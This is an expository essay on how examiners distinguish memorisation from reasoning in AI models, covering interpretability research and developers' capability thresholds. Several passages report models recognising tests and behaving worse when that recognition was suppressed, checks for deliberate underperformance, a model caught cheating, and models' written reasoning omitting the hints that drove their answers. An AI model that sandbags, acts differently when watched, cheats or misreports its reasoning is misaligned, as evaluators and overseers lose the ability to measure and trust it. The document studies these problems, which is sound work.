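The final answers could have leaked, because some contributors had used AI tools while solving their problems, and Chandra and colleagues say they can't rule this out. But they report that they first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the experts' solutions contained subtle errors and that Astra had been right. A leaked solution would have led Astra to the experts' wrong answer. This is strong evidence that Astra worked out those few problems, and it makes a leak a less likely explanation of the rest.

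Open problems in mathematics provide a stricter test. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed in a plane. A square grid of 100 points, with neighbours one unit apart, has 180 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month. No disproof had been published before, so a model that repeated what mathematicians had written would have got the answer wrong.

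A new proof also avoids a problem with published test scores, where readers have to trust that the examiner kept the questions secret. Nobody knew the answer beforehand, and mathematicians can check the proof regardless of who or what wrote it.

Unpublished ideas can still reach a developer. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, led to a dispute over whether this had happened. Live Science reported in September 2026 that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if a hint did help, a person or a model had to turn it into a complete proof.

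Even when a system has no stored answer, it might find a new one by trying a huge number of approaches and keeping whichever passes a check. According to the same report, about 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, or about a hundred years of work for a single agent. Blind search still would not have been enough, because the number of possible arguments grows exponentially with their length. The agents must have had good ideas about where to look, but the proof doesn't show how many bad ideas they also had.

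These results don't establish breadth either. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem, yet the listed score for the GPT-5.6 models on ARC-AGI-3 is 7.78 per cent. Part of the failure came from the set-up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. It then completed all six levels of one game, where no leading model on the official list had got past the first. Eight of the eleven people who tried that game had finished it. But even three times 7.78 per cent is only about 23 per cent.

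The physics problems are also narrow in that each has a precise question and an answer that a program can check. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists also have to decide which questions are worth asking and find an easier one when the first proves too hard. In their experience, current agents are not good at this, though they admit they can't quantify it.

### Where retrieval and reasoning mix

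The physics agents remembered formulas and worked out how to use them, as a good physicist does. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) roughly measures how much different tasks depend on memory. Researchers altered models' weights to remove memorised passages, after which the models could reproduce only 3 to 16 per cent as many as before. The models' scores were 95 to 106 per cent of their original level on logical reasoning, 74 to 86 per cent on factual questions without a text to consult, and 66 to 74 per cent on arithmetic-heavy mathematics.

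Surprisingly, arithmetic suffered more than factual recall. The models may have relied partly on remembered sums, or arithmetic may just be easier to disrupt, since one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. Either way, an examiner often has to ask whether a model reasoned or retrieved at a particular step, not just on a particular kind of task.

Answers alone can sometimes show whether a model retrieved a solution or worked it out. If it keeps giving the old answer after the numbers in a question change, it has retrieved that answer. If it solves problems whose answers nobody had, it has worked them out by some method. It is harder to tell in the common case where a model correctly answers a familiar question that may have been in its training data. The answer doesn't show which the model did, so the examiner can only ask similar questions and infer that it probably used the same method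 for all of them.

An examiner also can't tell two general methods apart by their answers if the methods always agree. For example, one adding program might carry from column to column, while another looks up the sums of pairs of digits in a stored table and combines them. Both would add numbers of any length correctly. The difference wouldn't matter for many purposes, but it would if one program had a rare fault that the test questions had missed.

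Examiners who study a model's outputs to learn how it reached its answers have learned mostly from its mistakes, such as giving the old answer to a changed question or using the formula for the wrong number of dimensions. The best models now make few mistakes. With web access, GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem in *TheoPhysEval*, which no other agent solved either, and GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, so there are no failed levels to examine.

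## What looking inside a model can and cannot show

If a model makes no mistakes, an examiner can learn little more from its answers, but a developer can still read every weight in the network and record every number it calculates on the way to an answer. Working out what those numbers do is hard, because nobody chose them by hand and a large model has billions of them. Interpretability is the study of these internal computations.

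### A network that memorised first and calculated later

The clearest case involves very small networks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained them to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 plus 20 makes 7 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). Each network was trained on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, so it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent.

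Scores on the practice pairs can't tell the two stages apart, because they are perfect in both. To find out what had changed, Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the finished network used. It treats each number as an angle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. For a number a, it calculates the sine and cosine of wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how far round the circle each step goes. It then combines the two numbers with a rule from school trigonometry,

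cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

and a similar rule for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

The network needs several values of k. In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely, these were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With k = 14 alone, an answer that is off by eight would score 0.998, because eight steps of 14 make 112, almost a full circle. If all five values count equally, that answer totals about 1.4, while the right one totals 5.

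Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. Without the five frequencies (the waves for the five values of k), the network did no better than chance, but it did slightly better than before when they removed everything else.

They also used the frequencies to study how the network changed during training. At first, removing them made little difference to the practice pairs, since the memorised answers didn't depend on them. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, removing them did more and more damage, although the network's results with the frequencies left in hardly changed on either practice pairs or new ones. The network was building its general method during this time, but even a test on new pairs would not have shown it. The network lost its memorised answers and started doing well on new pairs only afterwards. The training penalised large weights,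 and the general method needed smaller weights than the memorised list. Without this penalty or some similar pressure, the networks never switched to the general method.

So an inspector can sometimes tell memory from calculation when test scores aren't enough. But Nanda and colleagues could follow the change only because they already knew which frequencies the finished network used, and finding those frequencies took a lot of manual work. They also couldn't predict when accuracy would jump.

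### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. A single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers built an approximate copy out of 30 million simpler units, called features, many of which respond to something a person can name. They traced which features led to an answer in the copy, then tested the result by suppressing or swapping the same features in the original model.

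To add 36 and 59, the model uses two routes at once. One estimates the answer at about 92. The other works on the last digits, where a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so a rough estimate is enough to choose between them. The model answers 95, the one closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but their tracing had found no sign of this method. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. Someone inspecting a model therefore can't rely on its own account of its method.

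The model has memorised the table of one-digit sums, as children do, and Levesque would count that as part of knowing how to add. This is more than recitation because the model uses the same entry for very different tasks. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model filled in the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

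In another example, the model seems to have both recalled an answer and worked it out. It correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", but it might simply have memorised a similar sentence. Lindsey and colleagues found a route from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". But they also found a shortcut that led straight from Dallas to Austin.

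These results come from the cases where the tools worked. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the tools captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that four open models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a table of sums or a single general method. When a model works out 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the answer lies between 150 and 180, while others respond to different patterns, such as the first number being even. Each neuron makes some answers a little more likely, and together they make the right one, 158, the most likely.

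About 1.5 per cent of the neurons in each of the relevant layers were enough for good arithmetic, and the researchers matched 91 per cent of these to a rule they could describe. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums that rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. The model still got some of these sums right, partly because other rules made the right answer more likely.

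A bag of rules is much more compact than a table. One neuron can help with all of the roughly 26,000 subtractions of whole numbers up to 1,000 that have an answer between 150 and 180. Using the rules also involves some calculation, since the neuron can respond to this range only if the network has already computed the approximate difference. But unlike carrying from column to column, the rules are not guaranteed to cover every case. Nikankin and colleagues note that their models process a number such as 226 as a single unit, and that models that process one digit at a time might use a different method.

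### Two networks that draw the same skull

Block's example of two systems that behave alike but differ inside involved a machine too big to build. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that exist. Each takes the position of a point in a picture and gives its colour, so one picture shows everything the network can do. Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred the first network over many generations by choosing the pictures they liked, and ended up with one that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network with the same layout to copy the skull, using the standard method of adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. The two pictures are effectively identical.

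The bred network represents the skull's symmetry in its early layers and uses largely the same weights for both sides. In the copy, the two sides don't match until the final layer. Changing one weight in the bred network may widen the mouth or make the skull wink, but in the copy it only distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues say the copy has a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network stores one regularity in separate pieces, and entangled because changing one feature also disturbs others that should be independent.

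Either network will do for someone who only wants this skull, but the bred network is better for making a new face from it, because small changes to that network still produce faces. Neither network is intelligent, so comparing them can't show that intelligence requires good organisation. The comparison does show that a complete record of a system's behaviour can leave out something important about how the system would respond to further training.

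Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models are fractured too. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but when asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 instead of 9 in all three trials. GPT-4 gets both right, but they argue that it may still have separate methods for stationery and animals, all of which now work. That is possible, but if better answers don't count against the idea, the evidence for it has to come from inside the models.

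They predicted that fractured models would be clumsy with new material at the edge of human knowledge, the one prediction of theirs that we can check from outside. A year later, OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's conjecture about points one unit apart. This suggests that fracture in large models is either less common or less harmful than they feared. Their copy was also trained on only one skull, and they concede that a network trained on many might come to represent symmetry once for all of them.

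### Internal signals of recall and reasoning

Tracing every answer is laborious, so some researchers look for a single internal signal that separates recall from reasoning. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length, and recorded the 1,024 numbers in one layer of the network at the end of each question. Nabi reports that a single weighted sum of these numbers put 99.75 per cent of the questions in the right group.

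This is the strongest result of its kind from 2026, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning than it looks. A program that saw only which words each question contained got 96 per cent right, so the internal signal may show that a question is about mathematics, not that the model is reasoning. A memorised mathematics problem might well produce the same signal as a new one. Further training on word problems also turned the best weighted sum about 63 degrees from its original direction, so an inspector would have to find the signal again after each round of training.

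*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a better control. It identifies a feature in a Llama model that became active when a prompt encouraged step-by-step reasoning. When the model was told to write words such as "First" and "Therefore" without doing any calculation, the feature didn't respond in the same way, so it seems to track more than the look of the text. But the feature shows only that the model has started to reason, not how well it is reasoning.

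Networks repeatedly multiply their inputs by stored weights and add up the results. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) points out that one can describe this step either as combining the inputs or as retrieving what the weights store. There may be no sharp line between the two, and whether any test of a network's mechanism could clearly separate them "remains an open question".

### Several explanations for one behaviour

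Inspectors often describe what they find as a circuit, a small set of a network's parts and connections that produces a particular behaviour. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this is one of several ways to describe a mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption that each behaviour has one correct circuit, using networks small enough to search completely.

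One network studied by Méloux and colleagues had six neurons between its inputs and its output, and had learned to answer 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. A system can do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by looking separately for "only the first" and "only the second". They found 85 circuits in the network that each did the whole task perfectly. On average, each circuit fitted about 536 different accounts of its logical steps. In slightly larger networks, the typical number of explanations rose into the hundreds of thousands. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which gives some reason to hope that the problem is less severe in models that have to do many things.

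In the language models that researchers have checked, different circuits can still explain the same behavior. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found signs of this in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used riddles that take two steps. In one about *The Lion King*, the model has to get from the film to Simba and then to Scar. For each riddle, Yavuz chose twelve neurons and replaced their values with those from an easier question whose answer was the halfway point. The model then usually preferred "Simba" to "Scar". This worked for 28 riddles across three small models. In 17 of them, either of two sets of neurons with no member in common would have been enough, so nobody can identify one set as the place where the model gets its answer.

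Yavuz also shows how easy it is to misread a successful experiment. Switching off twelve neurons in a model that was answering questions about capital cities reduced its preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while switching off twelve random ones did almost nothing. The chosen neurons seemed to hold the answer, but giving them the values they had taken on questions about other capitals made almost no difference, so there was no sign that they held anything about the particular city.

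Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations may not matter if they all make good predictions. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms and predict the same results. An inspector who only wants to know whether a model uses a table could also accept many rival explanations, provided none involves a table. We can't learn much about that case from their own networks, because two inputs allow only four possible questions, and a table with four entries hardly differs from a rule.

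### The lack of an agreed internal mark

Even if we could trace every answer completely, we would still have to decide what counts as intelligence. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up measurements stored in a table and gets 83 per cent of a test right. The other uses Newton's formula, distance = ½ × g × time², and gets 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance. People who think that understanding consists in performance will prefer the table, while those who think it depends on what is inside the system will prefer the formula, because it represents how distance depends on time. The review doesn't choose between these views and reports that AI researchers have not agreed on an account of machine understanding.

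Choosing the formula wouldn't settle whether a machine is intelligent, since a pocket calculator can hold a formula. Block's "richness" of processing gives an inspector almost nothing to look for. Similarity to human thinking would be easier to look for, but requiring it would exclude Block's Martians, and perhaps Claude's way of adding 36 and 59. Kumar and colleagues would like one unified method for each subject, but they grant that people may sometimes hold several representations of the same thing, so we don't know whether humans would meet that requirement.

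Inspection is therefore better at ruling out intelligence than at establishing it. The program that replays people's moves on the public ARC-AGI-3 games contains a list of those moves, and finding that list is enough to rule out intelligence. Finding a general method shows only that the system can do the task the method is for. To establish by inspection that a model is intelligent, an inspector would have to know which methods, combined in which way, amount to intelligence, and nobody has proposed an answer that others accept.

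Finding nothing is also hard to interpret. With present tools, an inspector who finds no lookup table in a large model may have missed one. Failing to find a general method doesn't show that the model uses a table either, since it may use many partial rules or a method nobody has thought of.

### Predicting cases that nobody has tested

Interpretability researchers can reply that inspecting a model can be useful without certifying anything, because knowing how a system works can help predict where it will fail. For example, if Claude's route for estimating the size of a sum goes wrong but its separate route for the last digit works, its answer should be off by a multiple of ten.

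Some evidence suggests that a model's internal values reveal things its output doesn't. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, then studied the cases in which the model's written reasoning never mentioned the hint. Using the internal values at the end of the reasoning, a simple classifier could identify the hinted answer more than 86 per cent of the time for Qwen and Gemma models, though less often for Llama. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) found that internal values showed which steps of a model's reasoning mattered for the answer better than the text did. The researchers could use these values to identify important steps before the model had written the steps that followed.

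Both studies first had to train a classifier on cases where the researchers knew the answer. The classifier helps with more cases of the same kind, but someone trying to predict how a model will behave in unfamiliar conditions may have no such examples to train on.

Predictions from a known mechanism have had mixed results. In the arithmetic study, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that a model got right with 50 that it got wrong. They expected to find that too few of the model's rules covered the sums it got wrong, but on average more rules applied to those sums than to the ones it got right. The rules did favour the correct answer slightly more strongly on the sums the model got right. This partly explains the errors, but it isn't enough to predict which sums the model will get wrong.

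An explanation can also fail to carry over from one question to the next. The neurons Yavuz picked out had similar effects when the riddle was reworded, but much weaker effects on other riddles. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that switching off the circuit for one task damaged an unrelated task about as much as switching off that task's own circuit did. Circuits made up of individual neurons were more specific to a task but varied a good deal between examples. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a model may use different mechanisms for different examples of the same task, and the usual methods can merge these into a single circuit that misrepresents them all.

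To predict how a model will answer more questions of a familiar kind, testing it on a random sample of new ones is probably still better than tracing a circuit, because the test doesn't require anyone to understand the mechanism. Inspection is more useful for rare faults and for conditions that an examiner can't reproduce in a test. But it is also hardest in those cases to check that the model will use the mechanism the inspector has found.

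## What a capability threshold needs to know

AI developers have to decide how to guard a model long before anyone understands how it works. Most large developers use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they plan stronger safeguards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists these thresholds among the elements shared by twelve developers' policies. Showing that a model has a dangerous ability requires different evidence from showing that it lacks one.

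### Thresholds in current policies

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is currently the main barrier to developing these weapons. Anthropic has in mind a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

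No fixed score triggers this threshold. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed it. Instead, it wants developers to make a strong argument that using the model or stealing its weights won't make attackers significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under earlier, stricter versions of its policy, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has presented the full set of safeguards as a recommendation to the whole industry, which it can't promise to follow alone.

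*Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines OpenAI's two capability levels. A model with High capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical one could "introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". In cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development. The evidence for a model's level includes both test results and expert judgement, and a group of OpenAI's leaders recommends how to respond.

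Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Google DeepMind (2025) added one for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company starts with early-warning tests, then analyses the model's abilities more widely and decides explicitly whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added lower, "tracked" levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels trigger assessment and safeguards once a risk is significant, before it becomes critical.

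The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with part of the AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) sets no common threshold, so the companies that sign it define their own tiers of risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has tiers for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Signatories will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods to assess a risk, unless it "can be conclusively ruled out" with simpler ones.

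### Ruling a danger in

Suppose a lookup table held correct instructions for every step of making a weapon, including what to do when a step went wrong. A team that followed the table would get as far as a team advised by a specialist. The table would substitute for the specialist's expertise, which is all that Anthropic's threshold requires. Even if Block is right that such a table has no intelligence, that is no reason to leave it unguarded.

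The same is true of hacking. If a model breaks into a well-defended system during a test, it is able to break into that system, so one confirmed success can be enough, and the examiner doesn't need a theory of how the model thinks.

Most tests are less direct. To judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, examiners ask it about laboratory procedures and treat good answers as a sign that it could. This can cause a false alarm, because a model that had memorised the answers might be of little use in a laboratory. Examiners can guard against this while still relying on behaviour. They can ask new questions, or run a trial in which some people do a similar but harmless task with the model's help and others do it without.

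A false alarm also does less harm than a missed danger, at least to the public. It may delay a product or make a model refuse reasonable requests from biologists. So a developer who has good reason to think a model is dangerous, and only suspects that it memorised the test, should probably add safeguards before investigating.

How a model produces its answers matters more when a developer wants to predict how it will do on untested cases. Anthropic has separate thresholds for existing and for new chemical and biological weapons. A model that could only recite the scientific literature might reach the first threshold but not the second, however many questions about known weapons it answered. If a model works out its answers, success on known cases is a reason to expect some success on new ones. A developer that has tested only known cases therefore needs to find out which kind of model it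 has. It can often do this with new tests, such as problems whose answers nobody has published, but not by repeating the tests it already has.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a forecast. A model can reach it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other way is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the usual rate, when automation could plausibly account for much of the increase. Doubling the rate means fitting two years' progress into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, together they give a ninefold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9, so doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain in one year, not 18-fold.

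METR investigated how close Anthropic is to this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that abilities are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the speedup. The central estimate matches Anthropic's doubling, but the low end is well short of it.

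Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Forecasting whether progress will keep speeding up requires knowing what has caused it so far, and rising scores are compatible with several causes.

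### Ruling a danger out

A low score is much harder to use, because it shows what a model tended to do in the test, while the threshold concerns what the model is able to do, including for someone with more patience, better tools or a cleverer prompt. Elicitation is an examiner's effort to get a model to show the most it can do.

A model that fails every attempt in a test may still succeed when given more attempts. If it fails a task 100 times out of 100, its chance of success on each attempt could still be 3 per cent, because a model with that chance would fail all 100 about one time in twenty. Even if the true chance is only 1 per cent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of failing every time. This matters a great deal in hacking, where attempts take little effort and success is obvious, but less where each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory.

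Developers sometimes leave simple techniques out of their evaluations. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that in some evaluations it hadn't let the model make several attempts and keep the best, or hadn't prompted it to reason step by step. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating the model's abilities was low. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that its teams would not have to rush this work.

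Recent models show how large an underestimate can be. OpenAI's models scored far higher on the ARC-AGI-3 games when they could keep their earlier reasoning. If a policy had set a threshold at 90 per cent on these games, an examiner who used only the standard set-up would have reported that GPT-6 Astra was far below it, even though the same model, without retraining, was far above it with a different adapter.

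Models may also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use. For a random transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. In the same year, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the developer's published account of the model's tests) that the model had remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of its conversations with an automated auditor.

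Both figures are for models from 2025, and the second includes only suspicions the model stated. Neither figure shows that recognising a test lowers a model's score. A model that recognises an arithmetic test will presumably still do the sums. But if it treats a dangerous request as a trap and refuses, the examiner learns how cautious it is, not what it can do. It may be less cautious with a user whose request looks innocent. Anthropic warns in its current policy that AI may become increasingly able to "detect and manipulate testing".

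### Checks behind the answers

Developers have begun to look inside their models for the suspicion of being tested. Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal features associated with that suspicion in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reran some of the tests. In some cases the model then behaved worse, so the original results had made it look somewhat better than it was, which nobody could have learned by reading its answers.

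A model's written reasoning can tell outside evaluators more than its final answer does, although it may not describe the model's actual method. Models can also underperform deliberately. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI system's review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to have done so. The review also found many cases of the model cheating. METR also had OpenAI complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

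These checks address particular reasons why a low score might be wrong. If a model shows no sign of having recognised a test, and suppressing its internal signals that it is being tested doesn't change the score, then recognition probably doesn't explain the low score. The score might still be low because the testers didn't elicit the ability well. And since inspectors can trace only part of what a large model does, they can't yet show directly that it lacks an ability.

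Companies have therefore been unable to rule out some dangers. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models as High in cybersecurity, not Critical. It later announced that, based on new test results and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", which is a weaker claim than finding that a model has them.

Anthropic had a similar difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It concluded that the model was below a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed the threshold was becoming harder and took judgements "more subjective than we would like". So it also published a report on the risk that the model might commit sabotage, as it had promised to do for all future frontier models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

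A developer can also leave a margin and act well before a model reaches the dangerous level, as DeepMind does with its tracked levels. But the developer has to know how wide the margin should be, which Anthropic also found hard. One of its early policies mentioned a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale, but in 2024 the company reported that its techniques couldn't give confident predictions of that kind. It used observations and rough estimates instead.

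### Tests that models outgrow

To find the limit of a model's ability, an examiner needs tasks that the model fails. If the model completes every task, the examiner learns only that the limit is higher. METR measures this limit with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original figures took people eight hours or less.

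Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. They find time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new, harder tasks. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

Longer tasks are expensive because someone has to measure how long people take to complete them. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost for 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two specialists attempt every task would take 3,200 hours of work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks. At METR's doubling rate, a model with a 27-hour horizon would be followed by one with a 32-hour horizon in less than a month.

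METR has also added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A developer might use such failures to argue that its models can't yet replace its research staff, since choosing what to investigate is a large part of a scientist's job. This is probably the best evidence of its kind at present, but it would be unwise to rely on it for long. A researcher has to read every proposed evaluation, whereas a computer can mark thousands of attempts at a programming task. Examiners will therefore find it much harder to tell a model that never has a good idea from one that has a good idea once in a hundred attempts. That difference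 matters if the model's users can pick out the good idea.

### A limit on how well models predict text

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a measure that models don't outgrow in this way. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The measure comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* by Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, who thinks that most progress in AI comes from training better compressors of text.

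Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. Suppose a text has four words, and the model gave the words that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. In the code lengths used for compression, these cost 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, an average of 2 bits a word. The perplexity is 2 to the power of that average,

2^((1 + 2 + 3 + 2)/4) = 2² = 4.

The model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words. A better model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. The average itself is called the loss, and engineers usually measure it on tokens, not whole words. They measure it after pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and being helpful.

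There is some evidence that loss tracks ability. Du and colleagues (2024) found that models of different sizes with the same pretraining loss performed the same on various tasks, provided that they had the same tokenizer and architecture and were trained on text from the same corpus. Loss can also keep falling after models reach full marks on a benchmark.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as a limit. The most important is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single measure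 of ability after all training:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. If the companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which is more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

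Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A low loss can help show that a model has an ability, but a model with a high loss may still have it. A limit meant to keep models below a certain level of capability needs the upper bound. Du's result doesn't conflict with this, because the models it concerned differed in size and in how much text they had learned from, not in how much reinforcement learning they had gone through.

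Kaplan also objects that a limit on loss would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning on smaller pretrained models, which may be less safe. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) adds a point from Anthropic's reply, that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train and then advance quickly as soon as the limit rose.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign a probability of zero to any Z in the test text, and a single zero makes the perplexity infinite, which is the worst possible score. An auditor would notice this trick, but a company might have an innocent reason for a subtler change, such as a new way of dividing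 text into tokens.

Pachocki had acknowledged several of these problems, including the omission of later training and the difficulty of comparing companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Most of the improvement in OpenAI's models over that time must have come from later stages of training.

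A limit on loss could still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied models whose weights anyone can download and found that, at a fixed perplexity, their abilities improved 52 per cent as fast as those of the best such models (range 35 to 75 per cent). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal for similar reasons, though they prefer others. The limit seems a reasonable way to slow progress, but staying within it would not show that a company's model was safe.

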